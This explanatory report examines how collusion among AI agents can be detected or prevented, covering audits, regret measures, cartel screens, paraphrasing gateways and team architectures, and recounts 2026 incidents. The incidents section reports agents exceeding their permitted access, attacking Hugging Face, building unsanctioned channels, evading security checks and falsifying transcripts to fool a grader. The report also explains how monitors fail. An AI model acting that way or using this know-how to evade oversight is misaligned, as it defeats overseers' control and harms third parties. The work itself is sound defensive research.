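Suppose the question is whether an invoice is inflated. The approver answers correctly 50% of the time from the invoice alone and 80% of the time when it also sees the requester's line of explanation. The trusted model improves from 50% to 60% with the same explanation. The gains are 30 and 10 points, so the gap is 20 points. Dividing by the approver's gain gives a normalised gap of two thirds, which means the trusted model does not get two thirds of the help that the approver gets from the explanation.

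The measure can expose messages that look exactly like honest ones. In the earlier coin scheme, only the approver can read the answer from the wording. If both readers would otherwise be right half the time, the gap is 50 points and the normalised gap is 1, even though the total variation distance (TV) between these messages and honest ones is zero. More generally, Anwar and colleagues prove that if the question is whether a message has hidden content, and the receiver always knows the answer, the normalised gap is 1 − TV, so better hiding makes the gap larger.

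The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not how long it is. A single bit can produce a large gap if it changes an important decision. This is an advantage because a single bit can also do a lot of harm.

### Tests of the gap

Current models have little ability to hide messages on their own, so Anwar and colleagues built the codes into their experiments. Most of the experiments involve one model that writes out its reasoning and then reads it back. The researchers consider the extension to two agents trivial, but they did not test a colluding pair.

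One experiment used three models trained on a puzzle about tracking a coin. One reasoned in ordinary words, one used two codewords, and one used four. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the receiver was the model with four codewords and the trusted reader was the model with none. It fell to 0.29 when the trusted reader already knew two of the codewords, and to about zero when the receiver and trusted reader were the same model. The gap also shrank when the trusted reader had more time to think, because it sometimes worked out the code.

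In another experiment, researchers trained models to hide a loan applicant's nationality in a summary of the application, using six different codes. Nationality determined the correct decision on the loan. The models trained on the code decided every case correctly. A trusted model trained on ordinary summaries scored between 48% and 74%, at least 27 points lower for every code.

The largest gap was overstated because the summaries were in a style unfamiliar to the trusted model. The model scored only 48% on one code, but 65% after it rewrote the summaries in its own style, which reduces the gap from 52 points to about 35.

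Anwar and colleagues compared this with paraphrasing, which Anthropic has used to check for hidden reasoning. If a model's reasoning works just as well after another model rewords it, the original wording probably carried no code. In the loan experiment, however, a light paraphrase fully removed only one of the six codes. A heavier paraphrase disrupted four but distorted facts in 16% of summaries, in one case changing annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses. Neither paraphrase removed the two codes that relied on the summary's meaning, since a faithful paraphrase preserves meaning.

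The gap also fails to reveal signals that an untrained model can read. In a further test, a model learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a negative tone and those of another in a positive tone. An untrained model could predict the loan decision from the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap, even though the summaries were passing on a bias. Colluding agents would also leave no gap if they relied on conventions any capable model would understand. The trusted model could read their signals, but the auditor would have to ask it the right question. When agents collude tacitly, there may be no message to test.

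### What the auditor has to get right

A gap of zero means only that the message didn't help the receiver with the auditor's question. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message helps with none of them but helps with a question not on the list. But because the message must be useless for every listed question, each added question further limits what the colluders can send without being detected. This works reasonably well for the payment company, which can list the frauds it fears most, but less well for auditing an agent with access to many kinds of confidential data.

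The auditor must also recreate the receiver's situation. A hidden note that means "same as yesterday" helps an approver with a memory of yesterday but not a copy without that memory. Anwar and colleagues prove that leaving out one such fact can reduce the gap to zero.

A poor choice of trusted model causes the opposite error. In one of Anwar and colleagues' examples, the message is an honest but noisy measurement of the answer. A competent reader is right 69% of the time, while a reader that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time. This leaves a gap of 19 points even though the message contains no hidden code. They suggest repeating the test with several trusted models, because a gap that persists with more capable ones is better evidence of a code.

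A receiver that recognises the audit could answer badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues reply that ignoring the message completely would look suspicious, so the receiver would have to match the trusted model's score. Auditors can make that harder by keeping the trusted model's identity secret or by using several trusted models. Anwar and colleagues didn't test this defence, and a model that often recognises tests might defeat it.

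Finally, the auditor needs access to a receiver it can question and to any secret key the receiver holds. The audit therefore can't be used in the haulage auction, where the agents belong to other firms and the company has to judge them by their bids.

### Comparing a group with honest cooperation

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits groups of agents by their actions as well as their conversations. In one of its three tasks, agents divide up software jobs. Each agent can claim one job, and the group scores points for finishing important work and loses points for high costs and duplicate claims. Because the scoring formula is known, the researchers can calculate what the group would have scored if an agent had chosen differently.

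An agent's regret is the highest score it could have achieved, given what the others did, minus its actual score. The "coalition advantage" is the other agents' average regret minus the suspects' average regret. If two suspects have an average regret of 1 and the other agents an average of 4, the coalition advantage is 3. Overall regret measures how far the whole group falls short of the best result, or of the result it reaches without collusion.

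Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel without any hint that they should collude. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19, but about half would be expected to rise by chance. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The conversations changed more clearly. A language model rating them for collusion from 0 to 5 scored them 0.51 higher on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

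A larger, 50-run test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, did find that coalition advantage increased by 2.18. Nakamura and colleagues had picked this model because its earlier result was high, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

They also saw agents plan to collude and then fail to act on the plan, which they call "collusion on paper". A monitor that checks messages would flag these agents, while one that checks results would correctly find little damage. But the monitor that checks results would also miss a warning sign, because the same agents might carry out their plan another time.

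Collusion is harder to detect from results in the hospital task, where departments schedule patients and a separate agent controls shared supplies. Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favour their own coalition while keeping the hospital's overall performance normal. Coalitions that included the supply agent usually came out ahead of the others while keeping overall regret between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest groups. Coalitions of departments alone also kept overall performance near normal, but their own regret was 0.2 to 0.32, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for coalitions with the supply agent. How much colluders could gain without visibly harming overall performance therefore depended largely on what they controlled.

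A hospital that tracked only total performance would have missed the successful coalitions. Coalition advantage can reveal them, but Nakamura and colleagues calculate it for agents they already know are in the coalition. An operator with 50 agents and no suspects would have to check 1,225 pairs, and at a false positive rate of 1% per pair would wrongly flag about 12. Most real jobs also lack an exact formula for the best result. Ghanem adds that Colosseum has not been tested against colluders that adapt to it.

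Reading the messages still helped when the agents wrote plainly. In another experiment, two agents had instructions to collude, and a language model read their private channel and reported any collusion to the whole group. Across 40 paired runs, the colluding agents' average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

### Screens that honest firms pass

Competition authorities have more experience judging conduct by its results. Those in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom screen bids for statistical signs of cartels. A suspicious pattern is rarely enough to convict anyone, but it can justify a search warrant or a closer investigation.

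*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when cartels know about the screens. In its model, firms bid in a long series of auctions, and the lowest bid wins. At a set date, a regulator examines the record of bids and investigates any firm that fails a test. An investigated firm faces an expected penalty.

A badly chosen test can strengthen a cartel. Suppose two haulage firms would like to share the work at €10,000 a job, but each cares so little about future profits that it would rather undercut the other now and take a whole job, so the cartel collapses. The regulator then introduces a test for sudden price changes, because these can indicate that a cartel has formed or broken up. If one firm now undercuts the other, it starts a price war, the price falls sharply, and both firms fail the test. If the penalty for failing is large enough, neither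 firm undercuts and the cartel becomes stable.

Ortner and colleagues propose "safe" tests to avoid this. A test is safe if a competitive firm's probability of passing approaches 1 as the record grows, in every market the regulator considers possible, even if the other firms are colluding. A firm that leaves a cartel and bids competitively will therefore almost certainly pass, so the cartel can't use the test to threaten it.

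Safe tests provably do not hurt competitive industries or significantly increase what a cartel can enforce. In some settings, they make every form of collusion in the model unsustainable, but there is no guarantee that a safe test will reduce collusion in every market.

One example concerns bids that are almost tied. In a cartel whose members know each other's costs, the most profitable scheme has the losers bid just above the winner, so that the winner can't be undercut cheaply. Competitive firms would not keep entering auctions that end in near ties, because preparing a bid costs money. A test for too many close bids is therefore safe, and it breaks up cartels when the weight their members place on future profits falls within a certain range.

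A cartel might respond by keeping its bids apart. Ortner and colleagues find signs of this in Japanese public procurement, where close bids are unusually rare. This pattern is suspicious too. Suppose a firm regularly wins at €9,500 and no rival ever bids between €9,500 and €9,700. The firm could bid €9,690, win just as often and earn €190 more each time, so a firm competing for profit would raise its bid. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) develops safe tests for patterns like this. The cartel can avoid both tests only by making its bids look more like competitive bids.

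The results rely on a long record and on the regulator's list of possible markets including the real one. The model also assumes that costs in one auction don't depend on costs in the last, apart from changes that everyone can observe. A more serious problem for AI agents is that the theorem counts a firm as competitive only if it always makes the most profitable bid it can, given what the others do. Agents that don't meet this definition aren't protected from false accusations. An honest agent that prefers round numbers doesn't meet it, and neither did the GPT sellers in Lee's market, which earned less than they would have by competing.

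### What it costs to look normal

The payment company can estimate how much colluders lose by staying hidden. Suppose each invoice is for goods worth €1,000, and honest invoices vary independently around a known market price with a standard deviation of 5%. An auditor checks the average price over n invoices and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The auditor will catch an average overcharge 95% of the time if it is at least

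3.29 × 5% / √n

| Invoices checked | Overcharge caught 95% of the time | Total stolen at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% | €1,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | €5,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.16% | €16,500 |

A pair of agents that overcharged by 10% would take €1 million over 10,000 invoices. To have a reasonable chance of escaping this audit, the pair must take less than 2% of that. The most it can take at that risk grows only with the square root of the number of invoices. The auditor doesn't need to know whether or how the agents communicate.

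The calculation depends heavily on knowing the market price. If the auditor's estimate of that price could be wrong by 1%, the agents can overcharge by 1% and the auditor can't tell the overcharge from an error in the estimate, however many invoices there are. Over 10,000 invoices they would take €100,000, about six times as much as in the table. Better data on prices would then help more than a longer record. In the block-building auctions, for example, information on timing more than halved what hidden colluders could take.

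Ghanem describes a similar tradeoff between stealth and the amount of hidden communication. This protects the company less than an audit of results, which limits how much money the agents can steal, because a few bits may be enough for them to collude.

### Effects that come too late or appear elsewhere

These methods work best when the harm is frequent, measurable and small each time. They fail if two agents release a single payment of €1 million to an account that empties within the hour, because the theft is obvious in the next day's accounts but the money is gone. A test with copies of the agents might reveal the plan beforehand, but Anwar and colleagues require the effects of a hidden message to appear during the test, so an instruction to wait until next year would produce no gap.

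Agents that keep memories between tasks make such delays easier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a planted document can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing unusual visible at either point. None of the benchmarks in this survey of 116 papers tests threats that build up across sessions.

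Rare harm is also hard to find in averages. If two code-reviewing agents approve one dangerous flaw in 1,000 changes, their approval rate barely rises. The rare thefts in the invoice example have to be small in total to escape notice, but a single flaw in a critical program can do enormous damage.

Sometimes the harm falls outside what the monitor measures. A bank that audits its agent's notices for accuracy and speed will find nothing wrong if the agent words them to tell a rival which customers will default. The bank later loses good customers and may blame the rival's lower rates. Similarly, members of the hospital coalitions benefited while total performance stayed normal.

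Results may also have an honest explanation, so safe tests have to clear competitive firms in every market the regulator considers possible. Colluders should therefore pass as well if their bids would make sense in any one of those markets. A regulator that knows more about firms' costs can rule out some of these markets and use stricter tests. Without that knowledge, it has to choose between missing some cartels and accusing some honest firms.

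Economists who study screens don't treat them as a complete defence. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, consider them alongside measures to contain collusion that authorities can't address more directly. Economists also still look for evidence of collusion in messages. Duso, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Public Communication and Collusion*, note that authorities increasingly rely on economic screens, and propose also using software to search companies' public statements for signs of coordination.

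### Measurements that would decide the question

The most useful measurement would be the share of their unmonitored gain that colluders can take before an alarm. To measure it, researchers would let colluding agents adapt over many rounds to a monitor that watches results. They would set the monitor's false positive rate using honest agents that run on the same models and make the same kinds of mistakes, and count only losses that the company can't recover. Watching results would be a strong defence for that task if the colluders kept 2% of their unmonitored gain, but would add little if they kept 80%. Neither Anwar and colleagues nor Nakamura and colleagues measured this.

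The answer will probably differ between tasks, so the experiment should include both routine payments and jobs where a single mistake can't be undone, such as approving code for a critical system. Researchers could also plant many kinds of collusion and count how many change any record the company keeps. They still need to test whether the steganographic gap survives when the receiver knows about the audit and tries to fail it.

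## Do today's agents collude without being noticed?

Two payment agents can collude in perfect secrecy only if they are able to coordinate undetectably and choose to do so. Even agents that meet both conditions may not have colluded yet. Researchers can test ability and willingness in experiments, but they would find it much harder to establish whether agents have already colluded undetectably in real use, because successful collusion would leave no detectable evidence.

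### Ability

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) reported the first broad tests. It broke hidden communication down into the skills it requires and tested language models on them, both individually and in groups. The models had limited ability, but GPT-4 was clearly better than the others. The paper also found that the ability to hide messages was growing faster than the ability of equally capable models to catch them. Those models are now several generations old, so their limits are weak evidence about what current models can do.

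By 2026, agents with access to tools could build strong hidden channels, but agents working independently often failed to settle on the same one. Tools seem to provide much of the ability to hide messages, since Anwar and colleagues found that models had little of it without them.

The failure to settle on one channel matters because most proofs about hidden messages assume the two sides have already agreed on a method. If a requester and an approver each pick one of 20 conventions that seem equally natural, they will match only 5% of the time. Agents that run on the same model or can talk openly beforehand should do better.

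Success in such a test proves that a model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The model may not have tried hard, or the researchers may not have given it the tools and instructions it needed.

### Willingness

Motwani and colleagues also explain how training could favour secret collusion even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. An agent usually has a main goal, such as profit, and some conditions on how to achieve it, such as not committing fraud. If colluding helps with the main goal, and the agent loses points only when someone catches it, then it scores highest by colluding undetected. Even when it might be caught, colluding raises its expected score if the expected penalty is smaller than the extra gain. However, agents trained under such a scoring rule might not discover how to collude.

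In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested willingness more directly by offering agents an unfair advantage in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and lie about what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players compete to gather apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. An agent could accept either a private channel to one other player or private strategic hints for the two of them. In the standard offer, agents were told that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. Refusing carried no penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

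Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The four smallest accepted every one of 500 offers of each tool. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. These rates are for the standard offer, which was one of six ways of wording it. The two models that refused it responded very differently to other offers:

| Offer | Qwen2.5-72B accepted | Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted |
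|---|---|---|
| Secret channel, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Secret hints, described as unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Secret channel, described neutrally | 58% | 100% |
| Secret hints, described neutrally | 90% | 49% |
| Fair tools, available to every player | 100% | 0% |

Qwen seems to have refused the secret tools because they were described as unfair, since it accepted the fair tools. Claude refused the fair tools too, so unfairness is less clearly the reason for its refusals. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the secret tools when the wording was neutral. A model that accepts a neutrally worded offer may not recognise it as collusion, but the other players are at the same disadvantage either way.

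An agent that is willing to collude also needs a partner that agrees. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time and Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. Without an explicit instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, although it still always accepted the private channel. Removing that instruction did not change the acceptance rates of the eight open-weight models.

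These results show that many models will take a ready-made opportunity to collude, even when told that it is unfair. They don't show that the models would look for such an opportunity, build a channel themselves or hide it from a monitor. The people running the game offered the tool, so an agent could reasonably treat it as part of the game, particularly in a game about lying. No agent betrayed a principal who had trusted it with money. In Liar's Bar, the tool came with hints instructing partners not to challenge each other, so the agents didn't have to work out how to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz found that partners coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead, but they tested this only with four small models.

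### The public message board

In two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, agents set up communication channels that nobody had given them. In the first, they used the German wiki whose logs Murtuza analysed. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by the agents, most of them on this wiki, which people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

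The agents had to look up answers on the web, usually to a series of five questions. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and, after a 43-minute break, about a minute for a later one. With so little time, an answer that another agent had already posted was very useful. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it, so sharing answers was collusion against its wishes. Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

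The first successful post appeared on 24 May. According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began to remove them as spam. The posts continued, and from 16 June the agents wrote to each other directly and in much larger numbers. At least one agent noticed the deletions and tried to preserve the group's notes.

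Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the posts almost completely stopped the next day. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI had found the board and intervened. The timing fits, but the posts would also have stopped if the task had ended. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that the public learned of the board only after Von Arx and Slade Byrd went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. By then, 103 days had passed since the first post.

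After Reuters reported the incident, OpenAI confirmed it and described it as misalignment, but did not say when it had learned of it, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident publicly, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports.

Anyone could read the posts on the public wiki, even those with tips on hiding from human monitors, so the theory of hidden messages does not explain why the collusion took so long to come out. People who could have recognised the posts as collusion either weren't looking at the wiki or didn't tell the public.

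### The attack on Hugging Face

The second incident involved a different set of agents, as far as Von Arx and colleagues can tell. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But from 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which the three spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

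People noticed parts of this activity several times. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first messages between agents on the internal service to May and describes the following sequence:

| Date | Who noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | It saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders, after a security alert | They traced the activity to a test and a message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
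| 5 July | OpenAI's responders, after an outage | They took the compromised service offline, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It publicly disclosed an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's responders, after another alert | They linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents and stopped the test |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. Part of the problem was therefore how people handled the evidence. A monitor with a high true positive rate gives little protection if the people who receive its alarms decide the alarms can wait.

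The architecture also failed in this incident, because the limits meant to isolate the agents did not hold. OpenAI concluded that no single control should be treated as fully robust, and that prevention and detection both need several independent layers.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a strong reason to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. As in *Sticky Collusion*, agents found an improper way around a requirement they could not meet.

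Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did. This is stronger evidence that agents are willing to collude than the games provide, because the agents built the channel, recruited each other and knew that they were exceeding their instructions. But it comes from only two models in an unusual test with some safeguards turned off.

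There is much less evidence that the agents wanted to hide from people. They rarely reasoned about deceiving humans, though they often discussed how to get past automated security checks, and they tried to tamper with their own transcripts to fool an automated grader they believed would read them. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of some actions, but all the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious.

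After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents on the board also began to authenticate their messages by signing them, and by the end of that day at least 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. Schroeder de Witt had warned that authentication would keep out undercover monitors. On the board, signing would have stopped a monitor from impersonating an agent that signed its messages, but the monitor could still have joined under a new name, because nobody checked who was behind a name when it first appeared.

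Neither incident took place in a product used by customers. OpenAI ran its production review system on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That test used a known attack in which the agents had made little effort to hide from people, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would catch better-hidden collusion.

### What investigators could have missed

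Investigators found most of the evidence about the attack by searching for mentions of a message board they already knew about. Wijk and colleagues received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected because they mentioned the board. To check how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

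This was a good check on how much of the board they had covered, but it could not show how many agents had coordinated elsewhere. They found signs of communication through other services, and judged that it was probably a small share of the total. The search would have missed any agent that used only an unknown channel.

They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. An auditor who uses a model to investigate copies of the same model has to consider whether the model might collude with them.

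OpenAI searched more widely by reviewing the written reasoning from past training and tests. It found rare cases in which agents had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and training had then rewarded this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases became much more common. A search like this can find collusion that nobody suspected, but only if the agents mention it in their reasoning.

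### Why finding nothing proves little

Undetectable collusion leaves no evidence that a monitor can see, so the known cases are a biased sample. Suppose that agents collude carelessly in 20 of 1,000 companies and undetectably in another 20. Auditors who catch 90% of the careless cases and none of the others will find 18 cases, all of them careless. They would find the same 18 if there were no undetectable collusion.

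The two incidents at OpenAI therefore show that agents sometimes collude in messages that people can read. The incidents can't show what share of collusion happens in such messages.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean audit should change the payment company's opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the agents are colluding divided by the probability that they are not:

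odds after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

Suppose the company initially sees a 20% chance that its two agents are colluding, which is odds of 0.25. Its auditor raises a false alarm on 5% of honest pairs. If the audit finds nothing, the result depends on how many colluding pairs the auditor would have caught:

| Colluding pairs the auditor would catch | Probability of collusion after a clean audit |
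|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 7% | 19.7% |
| 5% | 20% |

The third row shows the best possible result when the total variation distance is 0.02, as in the earlier examples. Even then, a clean audit provides almost no information. In the last row, collusion is indistinguishable from honest work, so the audit provides no information at all.

More audits help only if each has a new chance of finding collusion that earlier ones missed. Suppose the probability of collusion is 20% before any audits, and audits never raise false alarms. If each audit has an independent 50% chance of catching collusion, ten clean audits reduce the probability to about 0.02%. But the 50% could instead mean that the auditor always catches one kind of collusion and never catches another, equally common kind. In that case, the first clean audit reduces the probability to 11.1%, and the next nine don't change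 it.

None of this is evidence that hidden collusion is common. A clean audit should raise the estimated probability of collusion only if the auditor flags honest agents more often than colluding ones. The initial estimate of 20% also needs a justification, and someone who started at 0.1% would still have good reason to think collusion very unlikely.

### Evidence that could settle more

An audit's detection rate is the most important number in this calculation, and a company can measure it with a test. It could secretly instruct 50 pairs of agents to collude on test invoices and count how many pairs the auditor finds. If the auditor found 40, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%.

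That rate applies only to the kind of collusion the company planted. A team that knows how the monitor works should therefore design some of the cases, and the company should report the results for each kind separately. If the auditor finds nearly all the crude cases and none of the sophisticated ones, a clean audit of the real agents is good evidence only against crude collusion.

Tests of ability and willingness can help set the initial probability. If 300 pairs of agents are told to coordinate undetectably and all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%. If at most 10% of pairs would try it without being told to, undetectable collusion should affect fewer than one pair in 1,000. This estimate assumes that the agents did their best in the test, and it applies only to agents like those tested. Collusion can continue after its original reward ends, so researchers would also need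 to test agents that keep their memories of earlier work.

Other evidence may emerge later, as it did in both incidents. Von Arx and colleagues reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI searched old records of its models' reasoning. Companies that keep such records can search them again when they learn what to look for. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites by 10 September, although much of it was unconfirmed.

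Cases discovered independently of an audit can also be used to check it. If customer complaints revealed ten cases of collusion, and the auditor had already found six of them, the audit's detection rate for cases like these would be about 60%. Its rate for all collusion is probably lower, because collusion that is hard for an auditor to find is often hard for customers to notice too.

Any such count will leave out recent collusion if collusion usually takes months to be discovered. How quickly it becomes public also depends on whether companies report what they find. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for doing so and included six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had observed in the previous six months.

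## What architectural defences cost

Architectural defences restrict honest agents as well as colluding ones. If the payment company stopped its agents from exchanging any messages, it would prevent some collusion but would have to do much of their work itself. Defenders of detection can argue that a monitor is better, even if it misses some collusion, because it leaves honest agents free to work. This argument is stronger against restrictions that prevent more useful work.

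### Rewriting the agents' messages

A gateway that paraphrases every message can disrupt hidden content without having to find it. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) tested this on answers written by single models. Paraphrasing almost always cut the hidden content to less than two bits per answer. It did little harm to maths answers but reduced performance on open-ended requests by 8%.

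Agents that work as a team may lose more, because each one builds on what the others wrote. *Secret Collusion*, the 2024 post, reported a test in ChatDev, a system in which language models play the staff of a software company and develop a program by talking to each other. The agents attempted five small programs, including a maze generator and a poker game, ten times each:

| Messages between agents | Passed | Partly succeeded | Failed |
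|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Paraphrased without context | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Paraphrased with context | 3 | 14 | 33 |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that the loss is unacceptable, particularly since some capacity for hidden messages remained. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. One program, a painting tool, accounts for seven of the 15 passes with unaltered messages. Without it, the three conditions have 8, 4 and 2 passes in 40 attempts. The models are also at least two years old, and a current model would probably preserve more of a message's meaning.

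Small errors add up when messages pass through many agents. In another experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 rewrote each of 100 news articles eight times and answered factual questions about them after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%. Each rewrite changed the style, for example to suit teenagers, so a neutral paraphrase should lose less. But even if each rewrite preserved 98% of the facts, only 85% would survive eight of them.

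### What rewording cannot remove

Even a perfect paraphraser leaves some hidden content in place. *Secret Collusion* gives the example of an agent that can choose whether to write about birds or horses. A paraphraser might replace "pigeon" with "dove", but it can't replace a bird with a horse without changing what the message means.

Motwani and colleagues express this as a theorem. They treat writing as two steps, in which a model first picks a meaning and then picks the words. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and picks new words at random, so the sender's choice of words tells the receiver nothing. The hidden information in a message therefore can't exceed the entropy of its meaning:

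hidden information ≤ H(meaning)

Suppose the payment requester can choose among eight equally plausible explanations and word each one in 16 ways, which gives it 128 options, or 7 bits. An ideal paraphraser reduces this to 3 bits, still more than enough to mark an invoice as inflated. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because a receiver can misunderstand an ambiguous sentence.

The limit is most useful when honest agents have little choice about what to say. *Secret Collusion* found that the meaning of messages in ChatDev had low entropy, presumably because the task is so constrained, and suggests that open-ended conversations would have higher entropy. Paraphrasing should therefore remove most of the capacity for hidden messages in ChatDev, but its agents also performed much worse when their messages were paraphrased.

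A gateway could also change a message's meaning, but it would have to determine which changes are harmless. Motwani and colleagues point out that an agent may order its steps according to events the gateway can't observe. The gateway then can't determine whether the order is a signal or a requirement of the job. If it changes the order anyway, the sender and receiver have different records of what they agreed. Avoiding such mistakes could require giving the gateway almost all the information the agents have.

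Anwar and colleagues list codes that resist paraphrasing among the kinds of steganography that are otherwise hard to detect. *Despite Instructions* (2026) found that rewriting messages between frontier agents reduced the agents' hidden communication but did not end it.

### How the design of a team affects safety and usefulness

Designers also decide how to divide the work, which agents can talk to each other and what each one can remember. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) varies these choices across 13 designs. It tests each design on harmful requests from a malicious user and on ordinary tasks, in a web browser, on a desktop computer and in a coding environment.

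The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, the main model. In a star, a coordinator gives instructions to specialists that don't communicate with each other. In a chain, each specialist passes its output to the next, and in a mesh they all communicate directly.

| Design | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Browser: ordinary tasks completed | Coding: harmful tasks completed | Coding: ordinary tasks completed |
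|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Coordinator directing one agent step by step | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| Star of four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62.0% |

No design had both the fewest harmful completions and the most ordinary ones in any environment, but this is weak evidence that safety requires giving up much usefulness. In the browser, the safest design completed 39 of 42 ordinary tasks and the most useful designs completed 41, a difference that could easily be chance. In coding, the most useful design completed 35 of 50 ordinary tasks and 40 of 160 harmful ones, while the safest completed 29 and 15. The desktop results provide almost no evidence about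 the tradeoff, because the agents hardly ever completed an ordinary task there.

Least privilege poses a more troubling problem for the case for architecture. When Hagag and colleagues divided the browser's tools between two specialists, the share of harmful tasks completed rose from 10% to 38%. They suggest that specialists with narrow instructions can't see the harmful purpose of the whole task. Restricting what agents know can stop colluders from leaking secrets, but it can also stop honest agents from noticing that they are helping with a crime. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call such conflicts security-security tradeoffs.

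Shared memory creates a similar conflict. In the browser mesh, it raised the number of ordinary tasks completed from 34 to 41 out of 42 and barely changed the number of harmful tasks completed. A designer worried about collusion would want to remove it, because it gives agents another way to communicate and a place to store their plans.

These drawbacks may shrink as models improve. Hagag and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks, no matter how they divided the roles. But their experiments included no colluding agents or monitors, so they don't show which design best resists collusion.

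### When agents have different owners

The payment company can restrict both of its agents because it owns them. On the open internet, agents belong to many owners, and nobody sets the rules for all of them. *Secret Collusion* therefore doubted that designers could readily secure such a system in advance, and it described a common assumption that the system's security would depend on outside monitoring. Schroeder de Witt, who co-wrote it, later helped make the case for architectural defences in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which explains why owners may not adopt the necessary limits.

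One reason firms underinvest in architectural defences is that security is partly a public good. Suppose ten firms use the same marketplace, and each could install a gateway for €30,000 that would save all ten firms €8,000 each. Each gateway would save €80,000 in total, but the firm that paid for it would lose €22,000. Without a rule or a subsidy, none of them will install one.

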